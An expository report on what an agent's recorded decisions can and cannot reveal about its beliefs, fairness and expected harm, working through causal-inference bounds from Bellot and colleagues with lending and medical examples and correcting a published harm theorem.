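# Detecting discriminatory or harmful intent in an agent's decisions, and what behaviour alone can show

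## What it takes to infer a motive from choices

Inferring a motive from behaviour means working out, from what an agent did and what resulted, the combination of goals and beliefs that led it to act that way. Courts face this task when they hear discrimination claims, economists when they study hiring or bail, and AI developers when a language model does something harmful during a test. An observer can answer some questions about motive from a record of choices alone, but others provably require a different kind of evidence, however long the record is.

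Suppose a lender, either a loan officer or a piece of software, rejects an applicant from a minority group. Asking whether this was discrimination may mean asking any of four questions. The first is whether the decision depended on the applicant's group, so that an otherwise identical applicant from another group would have got the loan. The second is what the lender believed about the group, such as how often its members default. The third is what the lender wanted, which might be profit or keeping certain people out. The fourth is whom the rejection harmed, since some applicants would have repaid comfortably while the loan would have bankrupted others.

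Unequal treatment, hostility and harm do not always occur together. A lender that cares only about profit, and wrongly believes that a group often defaults, will reject its members. A lender that knows they repay well but dislikes them will also reject them, and the two lenders' decisions may be identical. A hostile lender can even benefit an applicant by refusing a loan that would have ruined him. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a delivery drone to separate goals from beliefs. The drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but even with a friendly goal it is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

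### Seeing, doing and imagining

All four questions involve comparing what happened with what might have happened. The usual tool for making such comparisons exact is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. It is a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable as a function of other variables and hidden factors, and a probability distribution over the hidden factors.

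*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses the example of a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. One hidden factor, the patient's age, is a value U spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest patients, those with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4. The threshold for treatment 1 is somewhat lower, assumed here to be 0.3.

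Among the patients observed in this clinic, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do (0.3 out of 0.8). Overriding the physicians and giving the whole population a single treatment would be an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves every other equation unchanged. If everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with only 30% if everyone received treatment 1. The ranking reverses because the physicians had been giving treatment 0 only to patients whom neither treatment would cure.

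A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, and an analyst wants to know whether treatment 0 would have worked. First, the analyst infers from the patient's treatment and outcome that U lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Second, the analyst changes the treatment to 0 and leaves U unchanged. Third, the analyst solves the equations again and finds that the patient recovers if U is below 0.4. That covers a fifth of the possible range, so the probability that treatment 0 would have worked is 20%.

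Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, divide causal knowledge into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). A complete model is enough to answer questions at all three levels, but investigators hardly ever have one. Instead, they have data from one level and need to answer a question at another.

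The clinic example showed that association can mislead about intervention. Interventions can mislead just as badly about counterfactuals, as Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate with two fair coins. One coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment. In one world, the other coin alone decides whether the patient survives, and the treatment does nothing. In a second world, treated patients survive if that coin lands heads and untreated patients survive if it lands tails. Half the treated and half the untreated patients survive in both worlds, so a randomised trial of any size will show no effect on the survival rate. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first world, and would certainly have lived without the treatment in the second.

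This is the normal situation. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which holds that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its lower-level data settle every higher-level question is zero. Answering a question at a given level requires knowledge from that level or above. There are exceptions. If the outcome simply copies the treatment, for example, a trial reveals everything. Bareinboim and colleagues also note that the theorem does not rule out causal inference. The inference does require extra knowledge, typically assumptions about which variables influence which.

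Some individual counterfactuals can be inferred from experiments, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete procedure for telling which ones. The joint outcome for one person under both treatments is not among them, unless one adds an assumption such as monotonicity, which here would mean that the treatment never hurts anybody. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) concludes that even randomised experiments cannot refute many counterfactual statements, although ideas of fairness towards individuals rest on them. An analyst who needs such a statement has to choose an assumption and disclose it. Experimental design can sometimes help. Park and Lee study systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input on the same unit, which makes it possible to infer certain counterfactuals from experiments.

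Whether the lender's decision depended on group is a question about an intervention, which involves changing the group on the application, keeping everything else the same, and seeing what the lender decides. Whether the rejection harmed this applicant is a counterfactual question. Working out what the lender believed and wanted requires a model of the lender as well as a model of the world.

### A model of the agent

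*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind, defines an agent's beliefs using two structural causal models. One describes the real environment. The other, the world model, represents the environment as the agent takes it to be and accounts for the agent's choices. A belief is any probability that follows from the world model, such as an 80% chance that approving a certain loan leads to repayment. The world model is a description that fits the behaviour, much as one can say that a bear hibernates because it expects food to run short. The paper makes no claim about how the agent stores any of this.

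It may be reasonable to assume that an agent has such a model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues for the stronger claim that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must encode a world model in its activations, the numerical states inside the network. The argument depends on the agent being good at a wide range of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when that competence fails, an analyst can construct a model that makes the agent's behaviour look competent but differs from the real dynamics. A narrow credit-scoring system could easily be such an agent, so a world model that fits its decisions might only make them look competent, without being a model the system holds.

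Bellot and colleagues connect the agent's model to the real environment with an assumption they call grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d it could take, its model assigns the same probabilities to all the observed variables as the environment does. This means P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d)), where V stands for the observed variables, P for the real probabilities and P̂ for the agent's. They suggest that this assumption might be reasonable for a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) in that same environment.

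Grounding is a strong assumption to make about a lender. If a grounded lender expects a group to default at a certain rate, the group does default at that rate. The assumption therefore rules out false stereotypes, a familiar kind of prejudice, before anyone examines the lender's decisions. It leaves open what the lender believes causes the defaults, and therefore what the lender believes would have happened if the same applicant had belonged to another group.

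A quantity is identified if the available data and assumptions determine a single value for it, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a range.

### One medical record, two world models

The central example in Bellot and colleagues shows how much can remain undetermined even when a system is grounded. An AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise the chance of recovery. The other variable is blood pressure, which is high (1) in 40% of cases and otherwise 0. The system is grounded, so it knows exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs under each treatment.

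Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Which treatment will the system prefer? The table shows two world models, A and B, each with five equally common hidden types of patient. Each entry lists the outcome under treatment 0 first and the outcome under treatment 1 second, where 1 means recovery.

| Hidden type | Natural blood pressure | Outcomes at natural pressure (A and B) | Pressure set to 1, model A | Pressure set to 1, model B |
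|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

At natural blood pressure, the models agree in every row, so both recommend treatment 1 and no record of treatments and outcomes from the original environment can distinguish them. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, model A still favours treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, while model B favours treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. Even years of observing the system in the original environment would not show which treatment it will choose after this change.

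The disagreement comes entirely from types 2, 3 and 5. Types 1 and 4 have a blood pressure of 1 with or without the drug, so the drug changes nothing for them, and the record already shows their outcomes. The other three types, who make up 60% of patients, have never been observed with a blood pressure of 1, so a world model can assign them any outcome at that pressure without contradicting the data.

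The record still narrows the possibilities. Treatment 1 succeeds with types 1 and 4, so its success rate under the new drug must be between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 succeeds only with type 4, so its rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent's expected advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, the limits that Bellot and colleagues derive. Without any data, the range would be −1 to 1. The agent's preference is partially identified, but the range includes zero, so the record doesn't determine which treatment the agent will choose.

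The general theorem for interventions of this sort has the same logic. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case, over all the world models that fit, is worse than the worst case of some alternative. The result depends heavily on how common the new condition already was. If 90% of patients had naturally had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 had cured all of those and treatment 0 half, the worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.9 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.55, so the agent would be certain to choose treatment 1. Data from an environment where somebody had manipulated blood pressure would also tighten the limits, provided that the agent was grounded there too. But if the agent learns that the mechanism behind blood pressure has changed and doesn't learn how, the range returns to its full width and past behaviour rules out nothing. A theorem about the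 agent's beliefs on fairness also relies on the fact that different models can fit the same record.

### What the framework assumes

On the poster for their paper, Bellot and colleagues describe their limits as needing no assumption about the agent beyond "competence". That word covers several separate assumptions, which are not equally plausible for every agent.

The observer has to know the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. In the example, this is recovery, which is recorded in the data. Suppose instead that the system has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which matches real recovery in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the guaranteed minimum advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64 for treatment 1, and from −0.8 to −0.82 for treatment 0. If there is no known link between the two notions, both minimums drop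 to −1 and the data are useless for inferring a motive. Inferring an unknown goal along with the beliefs is a harder problem, which has its own literature.

The agent must also choose whatever its world model ranks highest. This assumption can be relaxed by supposing that the agent ignores differences smaller than some margin. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the alternative is better by more than that margin in every model that fits.

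Grounding can also be approximate. If the agent's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 for any event, the paper reports minimums of −0.55 and −0.88. Those figures come from randomly sampling nearby distributions and keeping the worst result, which is likely to miss the extremes. Shifting 0.1 of the probability by hand in the least favourable direction gives −0.6 and −0.9, so the true uncertainty is slightly larger than the published example suggests.

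Given these assumptions, the agent's choices add little information. An observer who already knows that the system is grounded and maximises recovery can predict that it will settle on treatment 1 in the familiar environment, so seeing it do so adds nothing. A clinical trial in the same population would yield the same limits without an agent. The choices can still serve as a check on the assumptions. If the system kept prescribing treatment 0, the observer would know that at least one assumption was false, but not whether the system had a wrong belief, a different goal or a habit of choosing badly. When an agent is suspected of discrimination, the dispute is usually about which of these explains its choices.

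Finally, the record has to include some instances of every decision in every kind of case. This is in tension with the idea that the agent always takes the best option, so Bellot and colleagues imagine that it explores for a while first. Lenders have reasons not to explore. If a bank never lends to applicants of a certain description, nobody finds out how many would have repaid, and neither the bank nor its critics can check its beliefs about them against results. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that even with unlimited recorded episodes, the agent's planning procedure and its world model, an analyst may be unable to determine how much of the agent's performance is due to errors in the model. This can happen even when the model is exactly right about everything the agent encounters, because the ambiguity can lie entirely in the actions it never tried.

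## What a grounded agent's decisions show about discrimination

Suppose a lender did explore, and approved enough applicants of every description to learn how often each kind repays. Suppose also that it is grounded, so the repayment rates it expects are the ones that occur. An investigator with the complete record may be able to tell whether this lender discriminates, depending on whether they look for discrimination in the decision itself or in what the lender expects the decision to bring about.

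### Fairness of a decision

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined fairness as a property of decisions. They write A for the protected attribute, such as race, X for a person's other recorded features, Y for the outcome that somebody wants to predict, and Ŷ for the prediction or decision. In their lending example, Y is whether a client defaults and Ŷ is whether the client gets the loan. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and group a,

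P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every possible decision y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ(a′) is the decision that this same person would have received as a member of a′. Working it out takes the same three steps as the counterfactual about the clinic patient.

The last step, solving the equations again, can change much more than the group, because whatever the group influences changes with it. If belonging to a group makes it harder to find steady work, the counterfactual applicant outside that group may have a better job than the real one, and a lender that looks only at employment may decide differently about the two applicants. Counterfactual fairness is therefore a different requirement from the absence of differential treatment. To test for differential treatment, one changes only the group, or a signal of it, and keeps the rest of the file identical.

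An insurer may need to use race to set fair prices. Suppose aggressiveness makes drivers more likely to have accidents and to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. If it also uses race, it can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes with race, and what remains indicates aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model an ordinary regression on both variables is counterfactually fair, while deleting race from the data makes the prices unfair.

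Kusner and colleagues also prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the protected attribute does not influence. Suppose that prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of a group, and some of those people later default on loans because they have no job. An unprejudiced lender could predict these defaults perfectly, and its decisions would still be counterfactually unfair, because the applicants' group membership caused the defaults. Kusner and colleagues accept this result because they want decisions that do not pass on a disadvantage outside the applicant's control.

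To apply the definition, an analyst must decide what "the same person in another group" is like. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the analyst must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and on what basis to call one of them close to the actual world. Kusner and colleagues address one such choice, arguing that if race is a protected attribute, the mother's race should be protected too because it is a cause of the person's race. Other choices remain, such as whether the counterfactual applicant grew up on the same street.

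Even after the analyst has made all these choices, observational data and a diagram of what causes what are never enough to compute the measures on which counterfactual fairness rests. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that this holds even if no hidden factor affects two of the variables at once. The proof uses two models that have the same diagram and data but differ substantially in how fair they are.

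Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, therefore calculate ranges. They divide the association between a protected attribute and a decision into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The indirect effect runs through consequences of the attribute, such as a criminal record that reflects biased policing or judging, and the spurious effect runs through common causes, such as birthplace. They applied the method to COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They report a positive spurious effect on the score for African-American defendants compared with everyone else, and a negative direct effect of being old instead of young. As in Kusner's work, the quantity that might be unfair is the system's output, here a risk score.

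### Fairness of an expected outcome

Bellot and colleagues adapt counterfactual fairness into a statement about an agent's beliefs, which they call the counterfactual fairness gap. Let the protected attribute have two values, z0 and z1, with z0 as the baseline. Let c be the rest of what the agent knows about a case, d a decision, and Y the agent's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Write Ê for an average according to the agent's world model. The fairness gap is

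gap(d, c) = Ê[Y(d, z1) | z0, c] − Ê[Y(d) | z0, c].

The first term is how well the agent thinks decision d would have turned out for members of z0 if they had belonged to z1. The second is how well it expects the decision to turn out for them as members of z0. If a lender expects 60% of the z0 applicants it approves to repay, and believes 70% of them would have repaid as members of z1, the gap is 0.1.

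Kusner's formula compares the decisions made in the two worlds, although Bellot and colleagues describe it as comparing the utility of a decision in each. Kusner's paper carefully distinguishes Ŷ from Y. In the fairness gap, the decision d is the same in both terms, so only the outcome can differ. The gap therefore measures what the lender believes about the influence of group on repayment, not whether the lender would have made another decision about a member of z1.

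### Why the record leaves the gap open

Write E[Y | z0, c] for the real average outcome, under decision d, among members of z0 in context c. Theorem 5 in Bellot and colleagues' paper states that for a grounded agent

−E[Y | z0, c] ≤ gap(d, c) ≤ 1 − E[Y | z0, c],

and that no narrower range is correct.

The proof starts with the part of the gap that the record shows. Because the agent is grounded, its expectation for z0 members under decision d is the real average, E[Y | z0, c]. The other part, x, is the average outcome the agent thinks these people would have had in z1.

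To find out what the record implies about x, imagine putting everybody in context c into group z1 and taking decision d. Let q be the average outcome that the agent would expect. The people in context c come from two groups, so q is a weighted average:

q = P(z1 | c) × E[Y | z1, c] + P(z0 | c) × x.

The real average for z1 can stand in the first term because these people are in z1 already, and putting them there changes nothing. The step also relies on the decision coming after the group and the context, so that it can't alter either of them. Solving for x gives

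x = (q − P(z1 | c) × E[Y | z1, c]) / P(z0 | c).

The record contains everything on the right except q, so we need to find how far it limits q. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the members of z0 add between 0 and P(z0 | c), their own share, to the weighted average. Putting the smallest possible q into the equation gives x = 0, and the largest gives x = 1, which are the same limits that held before anyone looked at the data. Subtracting the known average E[Y | z0, c] from 0 and from 1 gives the two endpoints in the theorem.

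An agent could hold the beliefs at either end. In one world model, outcomes follow the record for people who stay in their own group, but anyone moved from z0 to z1 gets an outcome of 0. A second model is the same, except that anyone moved gets an outcome of 1. Both models fit the record perfectly because nobody in it has been moved.

An average outcome is always between 0 and 1, so the lower limit is never positive and the upper limit is never negative. A gap of zero therefore always fits, and the limits are always exactly 1 apart. For any decision or context, there is a world model with no gap, in which a hidden factor correlated with group, such as where a family lives, accounts for every difference in outcomes and changing the group alone would have no effect.

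This is worse than the position with the medical system, where the record could have settled the matter if high blood pressure had been common enough. There, the new drug would have fixed the blood pressure of all patients, including those who already had that level. The fairness gap concerns only members of z0, none of whom the record shows in z1, so it makes no difference how common z1 is. (Anyone checking the proof should know that the appendix states the theorem with the average for z1 where it should have the average for z0. The version in the main text is correct.)

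### A loan example

Suppose that 40% of the applicants in some context belong to z0 and 60% to z1. When the lender approves their loans, 60% of the z0 applicants and 80% of the z1 applicants repay. Let Y be 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. By Theorem 5, the lender's fairness gap for approving a loan lies between −0.6 and 0.4. The table gives four beliefs that a grounded lender could hold.

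| What the lender believes about z0 applicants | Their repayment rate had they been in z1 | Fairness gap | Repayment rate if all applicants were in z1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have defaulted as members of z1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hidden factors explain their lower rate, and group does nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Group explains the whole difference in rates | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| All would have repaid as members of z1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

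The beliefs in the top and bottom rows are bizarre, and an investigator would probably dismiss them. People argue about the middle two. One lender thinks z0 applicants repay less often because of something like the regional economy, which would have affected the same applicants just as much if they had been in another group. The other thinks being in z0 itself lowers repayment, perhaps because employers discriminate. Both lenders correctly expect repayment rates of 60% and 80%, so the record can't show which belief a lender holds.

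The 20-point difference in repayment is the sum of the fairness gap and whatever difference would remain between the two sets of people if all of them were in z1, so it does not measure the effect of group alone. The second part is a spurious effect in the sense that Rho and colleagues use. The fairness gap and the spurious effect are 0 and 0.2 for the lender who blames hidden factors, 0.2 and 0 for the lender who blames group, and 0.4 and −0.2 in the bottom row. The repayment rate of z1 does not affect the limits of the gap, which would still be −0.6 and 0.4 if every z1 applicant had repaid.

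More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, but a further assumption could. Suppose the investigator can assume that, in the lender's world model, group does not influence context, and no hidden factor affects both group and repayment among people in the same context. Then the z0 applicants would have repaid at the z1 rate had they been in z1, and the gap would be exactly 0.2. Bellot and colleagues use a medical example to show that such assumptions make an agent easier to predict. In the lender's case, however, the assumption is about what the lender believes causes what, which is what the investigator was trying to find out.

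### What an experiment could add

The last column of the table gives q, which is different in each row. It is the only unknown in the equation for x, and it is the sort of number an experiment can supply. Bellot and colleagues use the equation only to derive their limits. The derivation below also starts from that equation, but it is original to this report.

Assume that the agent is grounded in a second environment as well, where an experimenter assigns people to groups at random. The agent's q is then the real average outcome under decision d among people assigned to z1. The equation for x has no unknowns left, and the gap becomes

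gap(d, c) = (q − P(z1 | c) × E[Y | z1, c]) / P(z0 | c) − E[Y | z0, c].

In the loan example, the gap is (q − 0.48) / 0.4 − 0.6, where q is the share of applicants assigned to z1 who repay. Knowing q narrows the possible gap from a range of width 1 to a single value, which is 0 if 72% of these applicants repay and 0.2 if 80% do.

When applicants keep their own groups, their overall repayment rate is 0.72, because 60% of them repay at a rate of 0.8 and 40% at 0.6. The experiment measures how much this rate changes when everybody is in z1. The z1 applicants haven't changed, so the z0 applicants must account for the entire difference, and dividing it by their share of the population gives the average change per z0 applicant. A grounded lender's q must lie between 0.48 and 0.88, so a repayment rate outside that range would mean that the two environments do not match in the way the derivation requires.

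One condition is that the attribute must be binary. With a third group, the change in the overall rate would come from two sets of people, and the experiment would give only an average over both. This problem disappears if the experimenter records each person's own group before assigning a new one, because the experimenter can then measure x directly from the z0 members assigned to z1, without subtraction.

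The context must also be something that group membership does not affect. Suppose the context is an income of £30,000 and moving from z0 to z1 raises people's incomes. The people who earn £30,000 after the assignment are then not the people who earned it before, so the subtraction mixes two populations. *The Identification Power of Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2025), which studies how much analysts gain by pooling randomised and self-selected data, similarly requires that recorded characteristics capture any systematic difference between the two populations.

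The subtraction can also magnify errors, especially when the minority is small, so smaller minorities require larger experiments. If 1,000 applicants are assigned to z1 and about 72% repay, the usual 95% margin of error on q is about 0.03. Dividing by 0.4 turns this into a margin of about 0.07 on the gap, even if the other figures are known exactly. If z0 made up only 5% of applicants, the same experiment would leave a margin of about 0.5, which is nearly useless.

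The easiest condition to overlook is that the agent itself must be grounded in the experiment. If a university runs the study and the lender never hears of it, the study shows how group affects repayment, but the lender may believe something else. For an AI system, the condition might be reasonable if the developers included the randomised cases in its training.

An experimenter cannot assign an applicant's race but can assign a signal of it, such as the name on an application, and see how the lender responds. Hiring audits work this way. But the borrower behind the changed name is the same person and presumably repays exactly as before, so changing names does not reveal q. In a simulation, developers can set a borrower's attribute directly. They also write the effect of group on repayment themselves, so a system grounded there has learned that effect, whether or not it resembles any effect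 outside the simulation.

### Keeping everything else the same

Bellot and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no counterfactuals about particular people. Their direct discrimination gap is

Ê[Y(d, z1, c)] − Ê[Y(d, z0, c)],

the difference in expected outcome between setting everyone's group to z1 and setting it to z0, while setting all their other characteristics to c in both cases. It compares two interventions on the whole population. The intention is to isolate the part of the influence of group that does not pass through the other characteristics.

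Write p1 for the proportion of the whole population that belongs to z1 and has characteristics c, and y1 for the average outcome of those people under decision d. Let p0 and y0 be the same for z0. Theorem 9 states that the direct discrimination gap of a grounded agent lies between

p1 × y1 − p0 × y0 + p0 − 1 and p1 × y1 − p0 × y0 + 1 − p1,

and that these limits are also as narrow as possible.

Bellot and colleagues contrast this with the fairness gap, because behaviour does limit the direct gap. But those limits never rule out zero either. The lower limit can be rewritten as p1 × y1 + p0 × (1 − y0) − 1. Both y1 and 1 − y0 are at most 1, so the lower limit is at most p1 + p0 − 1, which can't be above zero because p1 and p0 are shares of one population. The upper limit can be rewritten as 1 − p1 × (1 − y1) − p0 × y0. By the same reasoning, it is at least 1 − p1 − p0, which can't be below zero.

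The range is no narrower than before. Its width is 2 − p1 − p0, which is at least 1. If all the applicants in the loan example share the same context, the direct gap lies between −0.36 and 0.64. If only a tenth of the lender's applicants fit the context, with the same split between the groups and the same repayment rates, the limits are about −0.94 and 0.96. With no data, they would be −1 and 1. The range is this wide because the direct gap is defined by what would happen if everybody had the characteristics c, but the record shows outcomes under c only for people who already have them. A detailed application form makes each context rare, so in realistic cases the record will reveal almost nothing about the direct gap.

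As with the fairness gap, an assumption about hidden factors would help. If the lender believes that no hidden factor affects repayment together with group or the other characteristics, its direct gap in the loan example is the plain difference of 0.2.

The adaptation also shifts from decisions to outcomes. Bellot and colleagues connect direct discrimination with the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using a protected attribute to make decisions. But their direct gap holds the decision fixed and measures an expected outcome. A lender's direct gap is therefore the same whether or not the lender uses group membership in its decisions.

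### If the lender is slightly wrong

All these results assume that the lender's expectations are exactly right. Bellot and colleagues note that an observer can adapt each limit to approximate grounding, which allows a margin of error, by taking the worst case over every set of probabilities within the margin. They work this out only for the medical system.

Suppose all applicants in the loan example share one context, and the lender's probability for any event can be off by up to 0.1. The z0 applicants who repay are 24% of all applicants (0.6 × 0.4). The lender could believe this share is anywhere from 14% to 34%, which implies a repayment rate for z0 of 35% to 85%, so a modest error about the whole population can be a serious stereotype about a minority. With errors of this size, the fairness gap can be anywhere from −0.85 to 0.65.

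Approximate grounding also weakens the experiment. Suppose that 80% of the applicants assigned to z1 repay, which implied a gap of 0.2 for a perfectly grounded lender. If the lender's q could be off by up to 0.1 and its other beliefs are accurate, q can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.88, the highest value that the other figures allow. The gap can then be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.4, so it could again be zero.

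### Beliefs and the word "intends"

Bellot and colleagues say that an AI system "intends" to be fair if its fairness gap is zero for every decision in every context. Because a gap of zero is always consistent with the record, they conclude that an observer can never establish from behaviour that a system intends to be unfair. The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition describes a belief about the causes of repayment, and a lender can act on such a belief in different ways or ignore it.

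Suppose a lender values a repaid loan at 1, a default at 0 and a refusal at 0.7, because after refusing it can invest the money elsewhere. It thinks that hidden factors explain the lower repayment rate of z0 applicants and that group itself has no effect on repayment. Its fairness gap is zero for approving loans, and also for refusing them, since the other investment pays the same whoever the applicant was. By the definition, this lender intends to be fair. Yet in the same context it approves every z1 applicant, because approving them is worth 0.8 on average, and refuses every z0 applicant, because approving them is worth only 0.6. It uses group as a sign of the hidden factors, which economists call statistical discrimination.

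Suppose that refusing is worth only 0.5, and that the lender believes group itself lowers repayment. Its gap for approving loans is 0.2, so by the definition it does not intend to be fair. But lending to either group is worth more than 0.5, so it approves everybody, and changing an applicant's group would not change the decision. Under Kusner's criterion, the lender that refuses everyone in z0 would count as unfair and the one that lends to everybody would count as fair, which is surely correct.

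A lender might also believe that group affects repayment but ignore group, even if this loses money, because the law forbids using it or because its managers think using it would be wrong. The framework does not naturally cover such a lender, since it assumes that agents choose whatever they expect to produce the most utility. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They note that a developer might train a system never to choose actions that count as harmful, whatever the expected utility, and that this would change their predictions about its behaviour.

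The example also excludes hostility. The observer is assumed to know the agent's utility, which here is repayment or the return on another investment. A lender that gave up good business to avoid dealing with members of z0 would be pursuing something else, and the investigator would have ruled out that possibility before looking at any decisions. A number that describes a lender's beliefs about repayment doesn't measure its goals.

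Despite the limits on the fairness gap, an investigator can still detect much of what people usually mean by discrimination. If the record includes everything the lender took into account, and the lender approves z1 applicants but refuses z0 applicants whose files are otherwise the same, then its decisions depend on group, and no theorem about its beliefs changes that. If the lender also had information that the record lacks, such as an impression from an interview, the investigator has to change only the group on a file and see whether the decision changes. Both methods can show differential treatment, but not whether the lender refused these people to keep them out or only to make money. Telling those apart requires a definition of intention that refers to what the agent was trying to achieve.

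## What a grounded agent's decisions show about harm

An investigator can ask whether an agent expected its decision to hurt anyone before asking what the agent was trying to achieve. Harm is easier to study than unfairness. A lender's record can never rule out a fairness gap of zero, because nobody in the record has moved from one group to another. But a lender that has explored has both approved and refused applicants of the same description, so an observer can compare how they fared. Sometimes this comparison is enough to prove that the lender expected to do harm.

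### Harm as a comparison

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. But Richens, Beard and Thompson point out in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that doctors prefer the mild one, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. Half of the patients killed by the harsh treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered on their own.

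Richens and colleagues base their definition of harm on the counterfactual comparative account from philosophy, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare her outcome with the one she would have had under a default action, such as no treatment. The harm is the average amount by which she would have been better off under the default, counting cases in which she would have been worse off as zero. The benefit is the average amount by which she would have been worse off under the default, counting all other cases as zero. The benefit minus the harm equals the difference in expected outcome between the action and the default. Both treatments improve the survival rate by 0.3, but the mild treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the harsh treatment has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

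Bellot and colleagues apply the same measure to an agent's world model. Let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, let d1 be the decision and let d0 be the baseline. The harm gap is

harm(d1, d0, c) = P̂(Y(d0) = 1, Y(d1) = 0 | c),

the probability, by the agent's own model, that the baseline would have succeeded and the decision fails.

The analyst has to choose a baseline to compare a decision with, and the verdict on harm can depend on that choice. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to give a treatment and she doesn't, Richens and colleagues compare her omission with giving the treatment, so it can count as harmful. For a passer-by who does nothing and has no duty of care, they use doing nothing as the baseline, so the harm is zero by definition. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan can harm the applicant if it had promised to lend, but may only have failed to help him if it owed him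 nothing. The analyst can't determine from outcome data what the bank owed the applicant.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a very large trial shows that a new drug succeeds with 70% of patients and the old one with 50%. E1 is the success rate of the decision (here, giving the new drug), and E0 is the success rate of the baseline (the old drug). Each patient receives only one of the drugs, so nobody observes the same patient's outcome under both.

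Let h be the share of patients whom the new drug harms, meaning that only the old drug would have worked for them. The old drug works for these patients and for those who would recover on either drug, so the latter make up E0 − h. The new drug also works for them, which leaves E1 − E0 + h for the patients whom only the new drug would cure. The remaining 1 − E1 − h would recover on neither. None of these shares can be negative, so

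max(0, E0 − E1) ≤ h ≤ min(E0, 1 − E1).

Every value of h within these limits gives a possible population, so a grounded agent could believe any of them. For the two drugs, the harm gap lies between 0 and 0.3. The table shows three world models that fit the trial equally well.

| Patients who would recover on | No harm | Some harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
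| Only the new drug | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Only the old drug (harmed) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Neither drug | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

The width of the range is the smallest of the four numbers E0, 1 − E0, E1 and 1 − E1. It is at most 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero if either option almost always succeeds or almost always fails. The range for the fairness gap always has width 1.

A moderate range for the share of a population harmed can still leave an individual case completely open. Suppose a patient in the trial took the new drug and did not recover, and his family wants to know whether he would have recovered on the old drug. The new drug fails in 30% of patients, and anywhere from none to all of those patients would have recovered on the old one. The probability that he would have recovered on the old drug could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

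### A mistake in the published theorem

Theorem 6 in Bellot and colleagues' paper gives the wrong limits for a grounded agent's harm gap. Its limits, max(0, E1 + E0 − 1) and min(E1, E0), are correct for the probability that the decision and the baseline would both succeed.

The mistake is clear when a decision always succeeds. Such a decision can't harm anyone, because harm requires it to fail. But if E1 is 1 and E0 is 0.5, both printed limits are 0.5, which would mean the decision harms half of all patients. For the two drugs, the printed range is 0.2 to 0.5. An investigator who relied on it would conclude that an agent prescribing the new drug expected to harm at least a fifth of its patients, when the agent may have believed it was harming nobody.

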